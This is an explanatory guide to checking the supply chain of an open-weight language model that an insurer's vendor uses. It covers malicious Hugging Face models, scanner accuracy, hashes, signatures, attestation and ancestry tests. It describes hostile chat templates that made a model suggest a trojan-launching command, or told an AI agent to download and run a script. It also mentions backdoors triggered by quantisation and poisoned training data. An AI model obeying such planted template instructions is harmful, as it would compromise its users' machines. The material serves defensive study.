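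The totals overstate the danger in some respects. A model's name in a program doesn't prove that anyone ran that code. The flagged model with the most references (976) is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for software tests. The study also uses the database's flags unchecked, so the 16,977 includes any false alarms. But a search for exact names misses programs that assemble the name while running or read it from elsewhere, and it can't cover commercial code like Clerkwell's.

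On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, of the security project Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. The models had 2,428 downloads by the next day, though one person can download a file several times. The hub held 226,310 GGUF repositories at the time, according to Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026). The scan also read 572,184 chat templates, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

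Two of the models, from an account called Mir2k, had a Windows program stored after their weights. The program would give an outsider control of the computer. Their templates included an instruction for the model to begin every reply with a command, which would start the program if the user ran it. The other three models came from an account called timdedid. When a user's message contained the words "What is", their template inserted an instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script.

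ThreatRoundup points out that loading these models did no harm by itself. For harm to occur, the user had to run the suggested command or have given an AI agent permission to run commands. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners flagged none of the files.

Nguyen and colleagues counted files that could be dangerous to load, whatever their publishers intended, while Düzgün counted files built to attack their users. The two figures don't conflict, but they aren't interchangeable. An unsafe file from an honest publisher still matters to Tarn, because a vendor that loads pickle files without restrictions would be exposed if someone took over the publisher's account and replaced the file with a malicious one.

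The count of five covers only malicious GGUF files, so it understates the number of hostile models on the hub. Ali and Case scanned 105,000 Hugging Face models from a six-week period in spring 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, mainly in pickle and formats that can contain it. They classify only two of the 41 as real-world malware, so some of the others may have been experiments or demonstrations. They kept scanning until 19 August and found 105 more malicious models, including two they classify as real-world malware. They found none among 40,000 models on Kaggle and ModelScope, a Chinese hub.

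The Mir2k case also shows how quickly a result can go out of date. The account uploaded its models on 22 and 24 November with harmless templates and changed them on the 26th. Anyone who had checked only the template on the 25th would have found nothing wrong. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that an identical copy of one file was still available on Ollama, another model download site, where it had 173 downloads. Disabling a repository also doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

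### How accurate the scanners are

Two research teams tested scanners on pickle-based files they had already sorted into malicious and harmless. Ali and Case used 84 malicious and 252 harmless files. Qin and colleagues added 715 files to the same 336, for a total of 92 malicious and 959 harmless. Each team also tested its own tool. Ali and Case's ModelShield opens the model in a closed environment and monitors what it does to the computer. Qin and colleagues' DITTO works through the pickle instructions without carrying out the risky ones, then asks a language model whether they look legitimate.

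| Tool | Malicious files caught (Ali and Case) | False alarms on harmless files (Ali and Case) | Malicious files caught (Qin and colleagues) | False alarms on harmless files (Qin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 94% | 6% | 100% | 29% |
| ModelScan | 89% | 6% | 92% | 5% |
| Fickling | 2% | 100% | 99% | 99.5% |
| ModelAudit | 98% | 36% | Not tested | Not tested |
| DynaHug | 100% | 100% | Not tested | Not tested |
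| ModelShield | 56% | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| DITTO | Not tested | Not tested | 100% | 0.7% |

Qin and colleagues' percentages exclude files that a tool couldn't read. ModelScan couldn't read about a fifth of the files, so its 92 per cent overstates how well it performed.

PickleScan's false-alarm rate was more than four times as high in the larger test. Hugging Face had no valid scan result for most of the added files, which may have been unusual in other ways too. A scanner's false-alarm rate depends on the files tested, so there is no single rate for a vendor to quote. Fickling's results varied even more, with the tool detecting 2 per cent of malicious files in one test and 99 per cent in the other. Ali and Case attribute this to archive formats that the tool couldn't read. If Clerkwell writes "we ran Fickling", Tarn learns very little without the version and the full output.

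ModelShield's 56 per cent result looks worse than it is. Of the 37 supposedly malicious files it missed, 23 ran but did nothing harmful, such as printing a message. Nine needed Windows or software that the test machine didn't have. Four failed before doing anything, and one turned out not to be malicious. ModelShield can only report what a file does while it is being observed, so a clean result is weaker evidence than an alarm.

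DITTO has the best figures, but its developers assembled the test and included two attacks they had devised. Its accuracy also depends on the language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of the default model, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, and with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no mistakes. A vendor that uses a tool like this should record which language model the tool used.

Results on newly uploaded models were less encouraging. Of the 41 malicious models that ModelShield found on Hugging Face, ModelScan detected 29%, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. This comparison favours ModelShield, because the 41 exclude any malicious models it missed. Ali and Case therefore ran the other scanners on 10,000 models and inspected every model they flagged. Together, the scanners flagged 565 models, of which eight were malicious, and ModelShield had caught five of those eight.

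### False alarms across the whole hub and on one file

In that check, about 70 alarms went off for every malicious model. This happens even with good scanners when hostile files are rare. Imagine a detector that catches every hostile file and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of harmless ones, which is better than nearly everything in the table. If Hugging Face ran it over all the repositories in Düzgün's scan, and the five he found were the only hostile ones, the false alarms would number:

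(3,273,389 − 5) × 0.01 ≈ 32,700

Only one alarm in about 6,500 would be real. If an analyst needed ten minutes per alarm, checking them all would take almost 5,500 hours, or about three years for one person.

The result doesn't depend much on the figure of five. If malicious models were as common across the hub as in Ali and Case's spring sample, there would be about 1,280 of them:

3,273,389 × 41 ÷ 105,000 ≈ 1,280

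The detector would still raise about 32,700 false alarms, which would make up 96 per cent of all its alarms. If the hub removed every flagged model, most of those it removed would be harmless, which helps to explain why it attaches labels such as "caution" instead.

Clerkwell has only one file to check. If the file is harmless, the same detector has a 99 per cent chance of raising no alarm. If it does raise one, the alarm is still probably false, for the same reason as before, but Clerkwell has to investigate only once, which might take an afternoon. Clerkwell can also reject the file without establishing whether it is hostile. It loses little if the file was harmless, because several other people may have published quantised copies of the same model, or Clerkwell could make its own. A hub can't reject files from thousands of publishers in this way.

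The false-alarm rate still matters to a buyer with many suppliers. If Tarn asked all 60 of its AI vendors for a scan, the imaginary detector would raise fewer than one false alarm on average. PickleScan, with the 29 per cent false-alarm rate from the larger test, would raise about 17 if every vendor used pickle. When vendors use safetensors instead, both they and Tarn avoid most of the work of investigating false alarms.

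Suppose that one model in 2,560 is malicious, as in the spring sample, and that the scanner catches 90 per cent of those. After a clean scan, the chance that the file is malicious falls to roughly one in 25,600. That is a real improvement for a few seconds of computing, but the chance was already small. The figure is also an average over the whole hub. Someone attacking insurers through a specialised claims model would take more care than the average attacker, so the scanner's usual success rate might not apply.

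### What to ask Clerkwell for

Tarn should start with the file format and ask for a list of every file in the revision that Oxbow downloaded, not just the weights. Ideally, the list has safetensors or GGUF weights and no Python code. If the weights are in pickle, Clerkwell can convert them once, on a machine that holds nothing valuable, and give Oxbow only the converted file. Tarn should also ask for the text of the chat template. Clerkwell can compare it with Calder Lab's published version and explain any differences. ThreatRoundup recommends giving the runtime a reviewed template instead of trusting the one in the file. This would also stop a later change in the repository from reaching the product.

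Tarn needs the loader's name, version and actual lines of configuration. `trust_remote_code` should be off, and `weights_only` should be on if PyTorch opens a pickle file. If a model won't load without code from its repository, someone at Clerkwell should have read that code, and Oxbow should run the exact revision they read. Since researchers keep finding flaws in loaders, Tarn should also ask who installs security updates at Oxbow and how long that usually takes.

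Isolation limits the damage if a hostile file gets past the other defences. The program that runs the model has to read Tarn's claims, but it doesn't need to contact arbitrary internet addresses, hold Clerkwell's passwords or read other customers' files. Oxbow can show its network rules and the permissions of the account that runs the model. Isolation also matters for Clerkwell's developers, who may have tried a dozen models on laptops that also held the product's source code. Tarn should also ask whether the assistant can run commands or only search documents, because a template like timdedid's can do little through an assistant that can't run the script.

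A useful scan report gives the scanner's name and version, the scan date, the revision, and the file's hash, which ties the result to that exact file. It should also list anything the scanner couldn't read. A screenshot of the hub's "safe" label has none of this and may describe a different revision. Clerkwell should run a new scan for every new revision and explain alarms instead of deleting them from the report.

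The scanner also has to suit the file format. If smallbits published a GGUF file, a clean result from PickleScan is almost no evidence that the file is safe, because it contains no pickle. Tarn should ask for a scan that reads the template and looks for data after the weights. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, does both without running the model.

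## Hashes, signatures and signed build records

A clean scan report helps Tarn Mutual only if the scanned file is the one Oxbow Compute runs. A hash can show that two files are the same. A signature shows who vouches for a file, and an attestation is that person's signed account of how they made it.

### What a hash proves

A SHA-256 hash is 64 letters and digits long whatever the size of the file, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If the hash of Oxbow's file matches the one on the smallbits page, Oxbow's file is identical to the hub's.

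The value of the comparison depends on where the expected hash came from. An attacker who replaced the file on the hub could also change the hash shown on the page, so the two would still match. Tarn needs a hash that somebody recorded earlier and kept elsewhere, such as the one in Clerkwell's bill of materials. The G7 list includes an element for this hash. Even then, the hash itself doesn't show who issued it.

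A signature links the hash to a publisher. The publisher calculates it from the hash and a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this hash. If smallbits signed its copy, somebody who broke into its hub account could replace the file but couldn't produce a valid signature for the new one. Tarn still wouldn't know what smallbits had made the file from.

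For that, smallbits would have to sign a longer statement. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes three claims that a signer can make about a model: its hash, the process and inputs that produced it, or a property such as a test score. The signature prevents anyone else from changing the claim, but smallbits could still sign a false one.

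### Fixed revisions and internal mirrors

If Oxbow's software requests the smallbits repository by name, it gets whatever files are current that day, and the name can even pass to a different account. The publisher can also move a version label such as "v1.0" to another revision. A revision identifier always leads to the same files, because it is a hash computed from the repository's contents and history.

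A server fixed to the first revision of one of the malicious Mir2k models would have kept the original, harmless template, while one that fetched the newest files would have received the hostile instruction. Fixing a revision doesn't help if the first version is already bad.

Software that runs models often doesn't check what it downloads. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines KServe, a widely used open-source system for running models on groups of servers. Such a system can check the signatures on its programs before starting them, but KServe usually downloads the model after those checks, using a reference that can change, and doesn't compare the files with anything. Kliukovkin has proposed that the operator write the expected hash into the configuration, so that the server won't start if the files don't match.

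Speed isn't a good reason to skip the check. In Kliukovkin's measurements, computing the hash while the file arrived added less than 0.1 per cent to the delivery time, although reading the whole file again afterwards added up to 53 per cent. The proposed check takes place only once, so another program with access to the files could alter them later. If only the model program restarts, it reuses the files without checking them again. Tarn should therefore ask whether and when Oxbow checks the hash.

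A company that uses many models can put these checks in one place by running an internal mirror, its own store of approved models. Suppose Clerkwell sets one up and an engineer requests the smallbits copy. A machine with no customer data downloads a fixed revision. A security colleague scans the files, runs some tests, saves the licence and approves the model. The mirror keeps the files with their hashes, the repository, the revision, the date and the approver's name. Clerkwell then blocks its production machines from reaching Hugging Face and has Oxbow load the model from the mirror too.

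After that, smallbits can delete or replace its repository without affecting Tarn. Tarn can also ask for the approval record and compare the hash in it with the one Oxbow reports. But if the approval process misses a backdoor, the mirror could preserve the backdoored model for years.

### Signing a model with many files

Calder Lab might publish Calder-30B as twelve weight files along with configuration files, a tokenizer and a chat template. If the lab signed each file separately, an attacker could combine new weights with an old configuration file and every signature would still be valid. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) therefore developed a format with one signature for the whole set, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. A publisher can use its own keys or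 Sigstore, a free signing service. With Sigstore, signing takes six steps:

1. A program computes the hash of every file and writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path with its hash.
2. An engineer at Calder Lab logs in to the lab's release account.
3. The program creates a new pair of keys, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the public key to that account for about ten minutes.
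4. The program signs the manifest and discards the private key.
5. Sigstore records the signature in a public log that anyone can read and whose operator can add entries but not quietly remove them.
6. Calder Lab publishes the signature, the certificate and proof of the log entry in a small file next to the weights.

To check the result, a user recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and verifies the signature and log entry. The user must also specify whose signature to expect. Anyone can get a valid signature in their own name, so a check that accepted any signer would accept a stranger's altered copy. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore includes the expected identity and the login service that confirmed it.

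The public log helps if somebody misuses the release account. An employee who secretly signed a sabotaged version of Calder-30B would leave an entry there, but nobody would notice it unless the lab compared the log with its own list of releases.

A signature covers only the files in the manifest. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), people often change templates and other supporting files after signing, and publishers on open hubs rarely sign the whole release. If Calder Lab signed only its weights, the release could include a malicious template without invalidating the signature. GGUF files are safer in this respect because the template is normally in the same file as the weights.

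### Who signs models today

Signing models is still new. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) reports that one participant at an industry meeting in September 2024 said that verifying that a downloaded model came from its claimed author was an open problem. OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025.

A few large companies now sign their models. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs its Granite models, although its *Granite trust, safety and security* page still describes signing as "an experimental feature". OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle hub has also integrated the format.

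The signature behind a "signed" label may come from a distributor rather than the company that made the model. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows such a label on the catalogue page for Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, and tells users to check signatures with NVIDIA's certificate. A successful check shows that NVIDIA published the files, but users still rely on NVIDIA to have obtained the right ones from Meta.

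On Hugging Face, publishers can sign each change to a repository with a personal key, but few do. Studies from 2023 and 2024, including *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), put the share of models with such signatures below 2 per cent. Those figures predate OMS, so they are only a rough guide to current practice. Programmers don't usually sign their changes either. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59 per cent of 5.87 billion recorded software changes. The share that programmers signed deliberately is probably lower, because GitHub automatically signs changes made through its website.

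### Following the signatures to Tarn's model

Suppose Calder Lab signs Calder-30B, and fen-tunes checks the signature before starting work. Fine-tuning and quantisation change the weights throughout, so neither fen-tunes' weight files nor the smallbits copy matches Calder Lab's manifest. The only signature in the chain covers files that Oxbow doesn't have.

Some fine-tuners avoid part of this problem by publishing an adapter, a small separate file of numbers that a program adds to the base model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists adapters among the complications for signing, since the running model has parts from several sources. But an adapter leaves the base files unchanged, so Calder Lab's signature on them would remain valid until someone like smallbits merged the adapter into the base model and quantised the result.

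In Tarn's chain, each party must sign its own output and identify its input by hash. Here A is the hash of Calder Lab's manifest, B is the hash of fen-tunes' manifest and C is the hash of the smallbits file. Calder Lab signs a statement that it released A. fen-tunes signs one that it made B from A by training on a particular dataset, and smallbits signs one that it made C from B with a particular program. If Oxbow reports that it runs C, Tarn can follow the statements back to Calder Lab.

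SLSA, a standard for recording how software was built, already has fields for most of this. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists them as the builder's identity, the instructions, the parameters, the environment variables and the hashes of the inputs.

If a record is missing, the damage depends on whose it is:

| Missing record | What Tarn can still verify | What Tarn has to take on trust |
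|---|---|---|
| None | Every party's signed account, from C back to A | Whether the accounts are true |
| Calder Lab's | fen-tunes and smallbits state that C came from B and B from A | Whether A is really Calder Lab's release |
| fen-tunes' | smallbits states that C came from B, and Calder Lab released A | Whether B has anything to do with A |
| smallbits' | fen-tunes states that it made B from Calder Lab's A | Whether C, the file in use, has anything to do with B |
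| Both fen-tunes' and smallbits' | Calder Lab released A | The whole history of C before Clerkwell obtained it |

The last row is the most likely case for a product like Clerkwell's, because large companies are starting to sign their models and hobbyists mostly aren't. Clerkwell could truthfully say that its model "descends from a signed base model", but the signature would not be evidence that the model descends from that base.

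### Rebuilding a quantised copy

Even if smallbits signed C, Tarn would have only smallbits's word that C came from B. But quantising a model requires no private training data, so somebody else could repeat the step and check whether the hash matches. Software developers already do this. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that more than 96 per cent of the packages in one release of Debian, a free operating system, are bit-for-bit identical when rebuilt.

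Liu and Tsai looked at 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face to find out whether a stranger could do the same for quantised models. For 148 of them, the full-precision weights were available, and so was the calibration file, which holds statistics that guide the rounding, if one was used. But none of the 198 recorded enough about how the publisher had run the conversion. Nineteen model cards named the release of llama.cpp, the usual conversion program, and none gave the compiler, the type of processor or the arithmetic settings.

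Those details matter because computers round numbers in different ways. To calculate a × b + c, one processor may round after the multiplication and again after the addition, while another rounds only once, at the end. The results sometimes differ in the last digit, which can be enough to make the program choose a different scale for a block of weights and so store different numbers. Two honest people can therefore quantise the same model with the same program and get files with different hashes.

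Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories. They reproduced only one using just what the model cards disclosed. After they supplied the arithmetic setting and the exact number format of each part of the model, they reproduced seven on an ordinary PC processor. The eighth, from an older release of llama.cpp, never matched. Separately, they couldn't recreate a publisher's calibration file from its source text, so publishers need to release the file itself. Most of the remaining work is fairly easy for newly made copies. In their main test, one compiler setting made the results match on both types of processor, with no measurable loss of quality.

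It is tempting to accept a near match instead, but a small change can matter. Liu and Tsai altered the numbers for one word by amounts too small for their statistical tests to detect, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Recomputing a random sample of the blocks doesn't solve the problem either. If an attacker changed ten blocks and Tarn's expert checked 1 per cent of them all, the chance of finding a changed one would be:

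1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

With 500 changed blocks it would be over 99 per cent, so sampling works well against crude tampering and badly against careful tampering.

A simpler option is for Clerkwell to download fen-tunes' files, quantise them itself and keep the log, which removes smallbits from the chain. It would still have to test the result, because quantisation can activate an attack. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) cites research on models whose harmful behaviour appears only after someone reduces their precision. An honest conversion of such a model would produce the harmful version, and repeating the conversion would produce a matching hash.

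### Records of the training itself

Nobody outside fen-tunes can repeat the fine-tuning, because the insurance letters are private. Training also involves so much parallel arithmetic that even fen-tunes might not get identical weights twice. Several research groups have therefore designed systems that record training while it happens.

Erfan and colleagues describe four systems for producing signed build records. AIBoMGen produces a signed bill of materials during training, with hashes and details of the datasets, the model and the computing environment. Atlas records the model's whole history, using a public log and trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or alter. AICert uses hardware to tie the training settings and dataset hashes to the finished model. Laminator uses hardware to support signed statements about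 a model's properties. Without special hardware, a buyer has to trust whoever operates the recording system. Protected hardware shifts much of that trust to the chip's manufacturer and the program running inside the protected area.

All of this requires work from the producer before training starts. fen-tunes would have to settle on a fixed dataset, run the whole job through the recording system, and perhaps rent a particular type of machine. Computing the hash would be easy, since 50 million tokens of letters come to roughly 200 megabytes of text, which an ordinary computer can process in about a second. But fen-tunes couldn't add such a record to Calder-30B-Claims now without training the model again, and no contract obliges it to do that.

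A good training record would show which dataset was used, but not whether it was clean. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) concludes that even full access to the data and weights "does not meaningfully help in detecting poisoned models". It also points out that some developers publish their data as a list of web addresses they don't control. A hash of such a list wouldn't change if someone rewrote the pages. Safronov and colleagues, who propose signed links from the training data to the running system, warn that "trusted" doesn't necessarily mean secure.

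The record would be more useful after an incident. If fen-tunes turned out to have used stolen letters, Tarn could search its vendors' records for the dataset's hash and find every model trained on it.

### The case for signing and the objections

Without signatures, everyone who downloads a model has to trust the hub and its staff, and trust that nobody has stolen the publisher's password. AI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, so the risk is real. An intruder at the hub could replace a signed model but couldn't sign the replacement as Calder Lab. The public log also makes it harder to send a special version to one victim, because a signature only passes the check if it is in the log, where everybody can see it. Supporters of signing compare it to the public logs of website certificates, which don't prevent false certificates but help people discover them.

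A signed model can be just as harmful as an unsigned one, and a vendor who offers a signature as proof of safety has misunderstood it. The signature identifies somebody to hold responsible, which is very useful if the signer is a company with an address and a reputation. For a pseudonymous account like fen-tunes, it shows only that this release and the last one were signed from the same account.

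Anyone who steals a long-lived key can sign as the publisher until somebody notices. Sigstore reduces this risk by discarding each key within minutes. An attacker who takes over the publisher's login can still get a new key, but the forged signature will appear in Sigstore's log.

The most serious objection is that few users check signatures. Kliukovkin writes that enforcing signature checks when a server downloads a model is still a manual job. If the server also accepts unsigned models, an attacker can delete the signature file instead of forging one. Clerkwell would need a rule that rejects any file from Calder Lab that lacks the lab's signature. It couldn't require signatures from every publisher on the hub, because that would rule out most models, including the one it uses.

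For an unsigned model, a hash that Clerkwell recorded when it approved the file gives much of the same protection, since it reveals any later replacement. The hash can't show who published the file or whether someone tampered with it before the download. If Clerkwell claims to check signatures, Tarn should ask for the output of a recent check, including the expected signer, and for the setting that stops the server when a check fails.

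### When the buyer never sees the file

Tarn has no file to hash, because Clerkwell sends the claims to Oxbow and gets back only text. If Oxbow reports a matching hash, Tarn and Clerkwell have to trust that report. Remote attestation can replace part of that trust with evidence from the hardware.

Oxbow would run its model software in a trusted execution environment. The hardware computes a hash of the software as it starts, and the software computes a hash of the weights before it loads them. Clerkwell then sends a random number. The hardware signs a report that contains this number and both hashes, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Clerkwell checks the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with the values it expects. Because the report includes the new random number, Oxbow can't reuse an old report.

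This is much better evidence than a log entry, but only under certain conditions. Someone has to have examined the software whose hash is in the report. Otherwise that software could compute the hash of one file and load another, or lower the model's precision after loading. The report also has to cover the encryption key for Clerkwell's connection, so that only the attested machine can read the claims. Otherwise Oxbow could use one machine to produce good reports and send the work to cheaper ones. Researchers have also repeatedly broken protected hardware, especially with physical access to the machine, which Oxbow has.

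Even a perfect report from Oxbow would cover only Oxbow's part of the service. Clerkwell writes the instructions, chooses which documents the model receives, and could send some claims to a different host. Tarn can ask Clerkwell to keep a report for each connection and match it to the claims sent over that connection, but Tarn would be relying on Clerkwell to do the matching. Even if the report confirms that Oxbow is running C, Tarn learns nothing new about how fen-tunes and smallbits made it.

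If Oxbow doesn't offer attested machines, it can keep a signed log of the model's hash at each load. Oxbow could falsify the log, but a false entry would be a specific, signed statement that Clerkwell could use against Oxbow in a dispute.

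## Tests for a model's ancestry and hidden behaviour

Questionnaire answers, bills of materials and signed logs all begin with somebody's statement, but Tarn Mutual can also get evidence from the model itself. Training from scratch starts with random numbers, whereas a model made from another one usually keeps much of its parent's pattern of weights and many of its ways of answering. An expert can therefore compare two models and judge whether they are related, whatever the vendor has written. This can also fill gaps in the lineage tags. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites research in which more than 60 per cent of models on the hub had no documented parent.

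Tests for ancestry now work well in ordinary cases. Tests for hidden behaviour are much less reliable.

### Comparing two models' answers

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only a model's answers. The tester draws many short random prompts whose continuation is hard to guess. "To be or not to" would be useless, because nearly every model continues it with "be". The tester sends each prompt to the suspect model and its possible parent, and records the first token of each reply. The test statistic is the share of prompts on which the two tokens match.

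Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so the tester needs controls, which are models that do similar work but are certainly not the suspect's ancestors. The suspect counts as related only if it agrees with the candidate parent significantly more than with every control.

Suppose Tarn wants to check that Clerkwell's assistant really runs a descendant of Calder-30B. The assistant's model agrees with Calder-30B on 62 per cent of 1,000 prompts, and with the closest of ten controls on 41 per cent. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary from one random set of prompts to another, is:

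√(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 1,000 + 0.41 × 0.59 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0219

The gap of 0.21 is therefore about 9.6 standard errors. If the two true rates were equal, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a billion billion tests. Comparing against ten controls makes a false positive more likely, so the method also tightens its threshold. The smallest of the ten probabilities must be below 0.05 ÷ 10, the next below 0.05 ÷ 9, and so on. Here even the probability for the closest control is far below the strictest threshold.

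Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on two collections of popular Hugging Face models. One had 100 derived models with 1 to 4 billion weights, and the other had 383 with fewer than a billion. Precision is the share of the test's positive results that were correct, and recall is the share of true parent-child pairs it found.

| Prompts per model | Precision, larger models | Recall, larger models | Precision, smaller models | Recall, smaller models |
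|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Recall rises with more prompts, but precision falls because the test also begins to detect small, real similarities between models that have no common ancestor. The choice of controls matters even more. With only four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55 per cent for the larger models and to below 10 per cent for the smaller ones, which included specialised medical and coding models. Tarn's controls should therefore include other models trained on insurance text. Otherwise the test may detect only a writing style common to insurance models.

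The largest model in the study had 4 billion weights, so the error rates may differ for Calder-30B. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that nobody had altered the model to evade the test.

Even a gap of 9.6 standard errors doesn't show that anyone copied weights. Somebody could have trained a new model on Calder-30B's answers (distillation) or on much of the same data. *TokenPrint* (2026) uses a different fingerprint to compare 32 models, and the group of related models with the highest average similarity shared no weights. The gap also doesn't show whether Calder-30B is the parent, the child or a sibling. Tarn would need release dates or other records to tell.

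### Comparing the weights

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, instead compare the weights of two models to test whether they began from separate sets of random numbers.

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small processing units. Their order is arbitrary, because the model would work just as well if they were shuffled and their connections adjusted to match. The random numbers used to start training determine which unit does which job, and fine-tuning rarely changes that. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. Unit 1 tends to pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on if the models are related, while the order is random if they are independent. The test measures how closely the order agrees in each layer and combines the results into one p-value, the probability of at least that much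 agreement between independent models.

Researchers tested all 210 pairs among 21 models of the same design, of which 69 pairs were related. For every related pair, the main tests gave a p-value too small for the computer to represent. One of the models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train its ancestor, Llama 2. In another experiment, the researchers trained two models on the same data from different random starts, and the test correctly treated them as independent.

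Someone who copies a model could defeat this version by shuffling the copy's units. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version, which compares two sets of weights that have to be shuffled together. It also separated the related pairs from the 141 unrelated ones, and it still worked after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. Unlike the first version, it has no mathematical guarantee about false alarms, so the evidence for its reliability comes from those experiments.

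Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent, because it has its own random start. Tarn can therefore learn more from both kinds of test than from either alone:

| Answers | Weights | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually similar | Related | One model came from the other, or both came from a common ancestor |
| Unusually similar | Unrelated | Somebody trained one model on the other's answers, or both on similar data |
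| Not unusually similar | Related | Heavy further training changed the answers |
| Not unusually similar | Unrelated | No sign of a link to this candidate |

The third case occurs. Zhu and colleagues also compared the models' outputs and found that CodeLlama, which Meta made from Llama 2, differed more from its parent than two unrelated models did.

### Checking the quantised copy

A statistical comparison can connect the smallbits copy to Calder-30B-Claims, which a hash can't do. Bin Adil and Aamir's free tool samples the same positions in two models' weights and measures how closely they match. A 4-bit GGUF copy of a model from the French company Mistral scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool read only 149 megabytes of a 4.4-gigabyte file, so Clerkwell could run this check in a morning.

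The tool was tested on 15 models whose makers had documented the parent. It identified all 13 true parents among its candidates and raised no false alarm on 107 unrelated pairs. Even with no errors in 107 independent trials, the actual false-alarm rate could be almost 3 per cent. Bin Adil and Aamir regard a false accusation as the worst error, so the tool names no parent when the evidence is close.

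Its reference database has 37 base models, and "no match" means only that none of them matched. If Tarn's policy excludes a certain developer, that result doesn't rule out a parent from that developer that is missing from the database. Confirming a named parent is much easier than ruling out every unnamed one. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the internal pattern associated with refusing a request, and it assigned all 76 derived models to the right one of six families. It has a similar limit, because the method always picked the closest of the six and every model in the test belonged to one of them.

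A merged model may have several parents. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a test that returns a set of likely parents and limits the chance of a false attribution. Bin Adil and Aamir can also estimate how much each parent contributed. In one merge with a published formula, they recovered the proportions to within 0.011.

Weight comparisons may also roughly show how much training took place. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on increasing shares of one dataset and measured how far the main directions in its weights had rotated. Similarity to the original fell from 0.976 with a tenth of the data to 0.889 with all of it. If fen-tunes reported a light fine-tune but the score was 0.2, Clerkwell would have reason to ask what else had been done to the model. Clerkwell could not tell from the score what the training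 had taught the model.

Some tests compare two models by running chosen text through both, so a dishonest tester can choose text that skews the result. *SELF* (2025) describes an attack on one such method, HuRef. The attacker searched for inputs that raised the apparent similarity of two unrelated models from 28 to 95 per cent, without changing either model. In a dispute, both sides should agree on how to choose the inputs before the test.

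### Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen

Two public disputes show how well such evidence withstands scrutiny when a company's reputation depends on it. On 30 June 2025, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a "mixture of experts" model with 72 billion weights, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. On 4 July, an anonymous group called HonestAGI published an analysis alleging that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's much smaller Qwen2.5-14B.

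In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) took four blocks of weights from each layer and calculated how widely the numbers in each block were spread. For each type of block, the spreads form a curve from the first layer to the last, and the researchers correlated the two models' curves. The four correlations averaged 0.927 (0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973), while most other pairs among the twelve models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. According to Zhang (2025), the group also pointed to a line in Huawei's released code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

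Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab also said it had referred to other open-source code under the relevant standards. That could explain the copyright line, since a company can reuse the code that runs a model without reusing its weights.

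Later results make the score of 0.927 for Pangu and Qwen look less remarkable. Chen and colleagues calculated the same kind of statistic for 27 pairs of unrelated models, and five scored above 0.927. The highest was 0.956, for Llama 2 and a DeepSeek model. If those pairs are typical, nearly one in five unrelated pairs would score higher than Pangu and Qwen.

The number is compatible with both Huawei's account and HonestAGI's. The ordinary derivatives in Chen and colleagues' sample, which didn't include Pangu, all scored 0.997 or more, but they had received fairly light further training. HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had converted Qwen into a different design and then trained it on up to 13 trillion tokens, which could well have lowered the score.

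Nobody settled the matter. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder found an archived copy. Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party could repeat the analysis.

### Upstage's Solar and Zhipu's GLM

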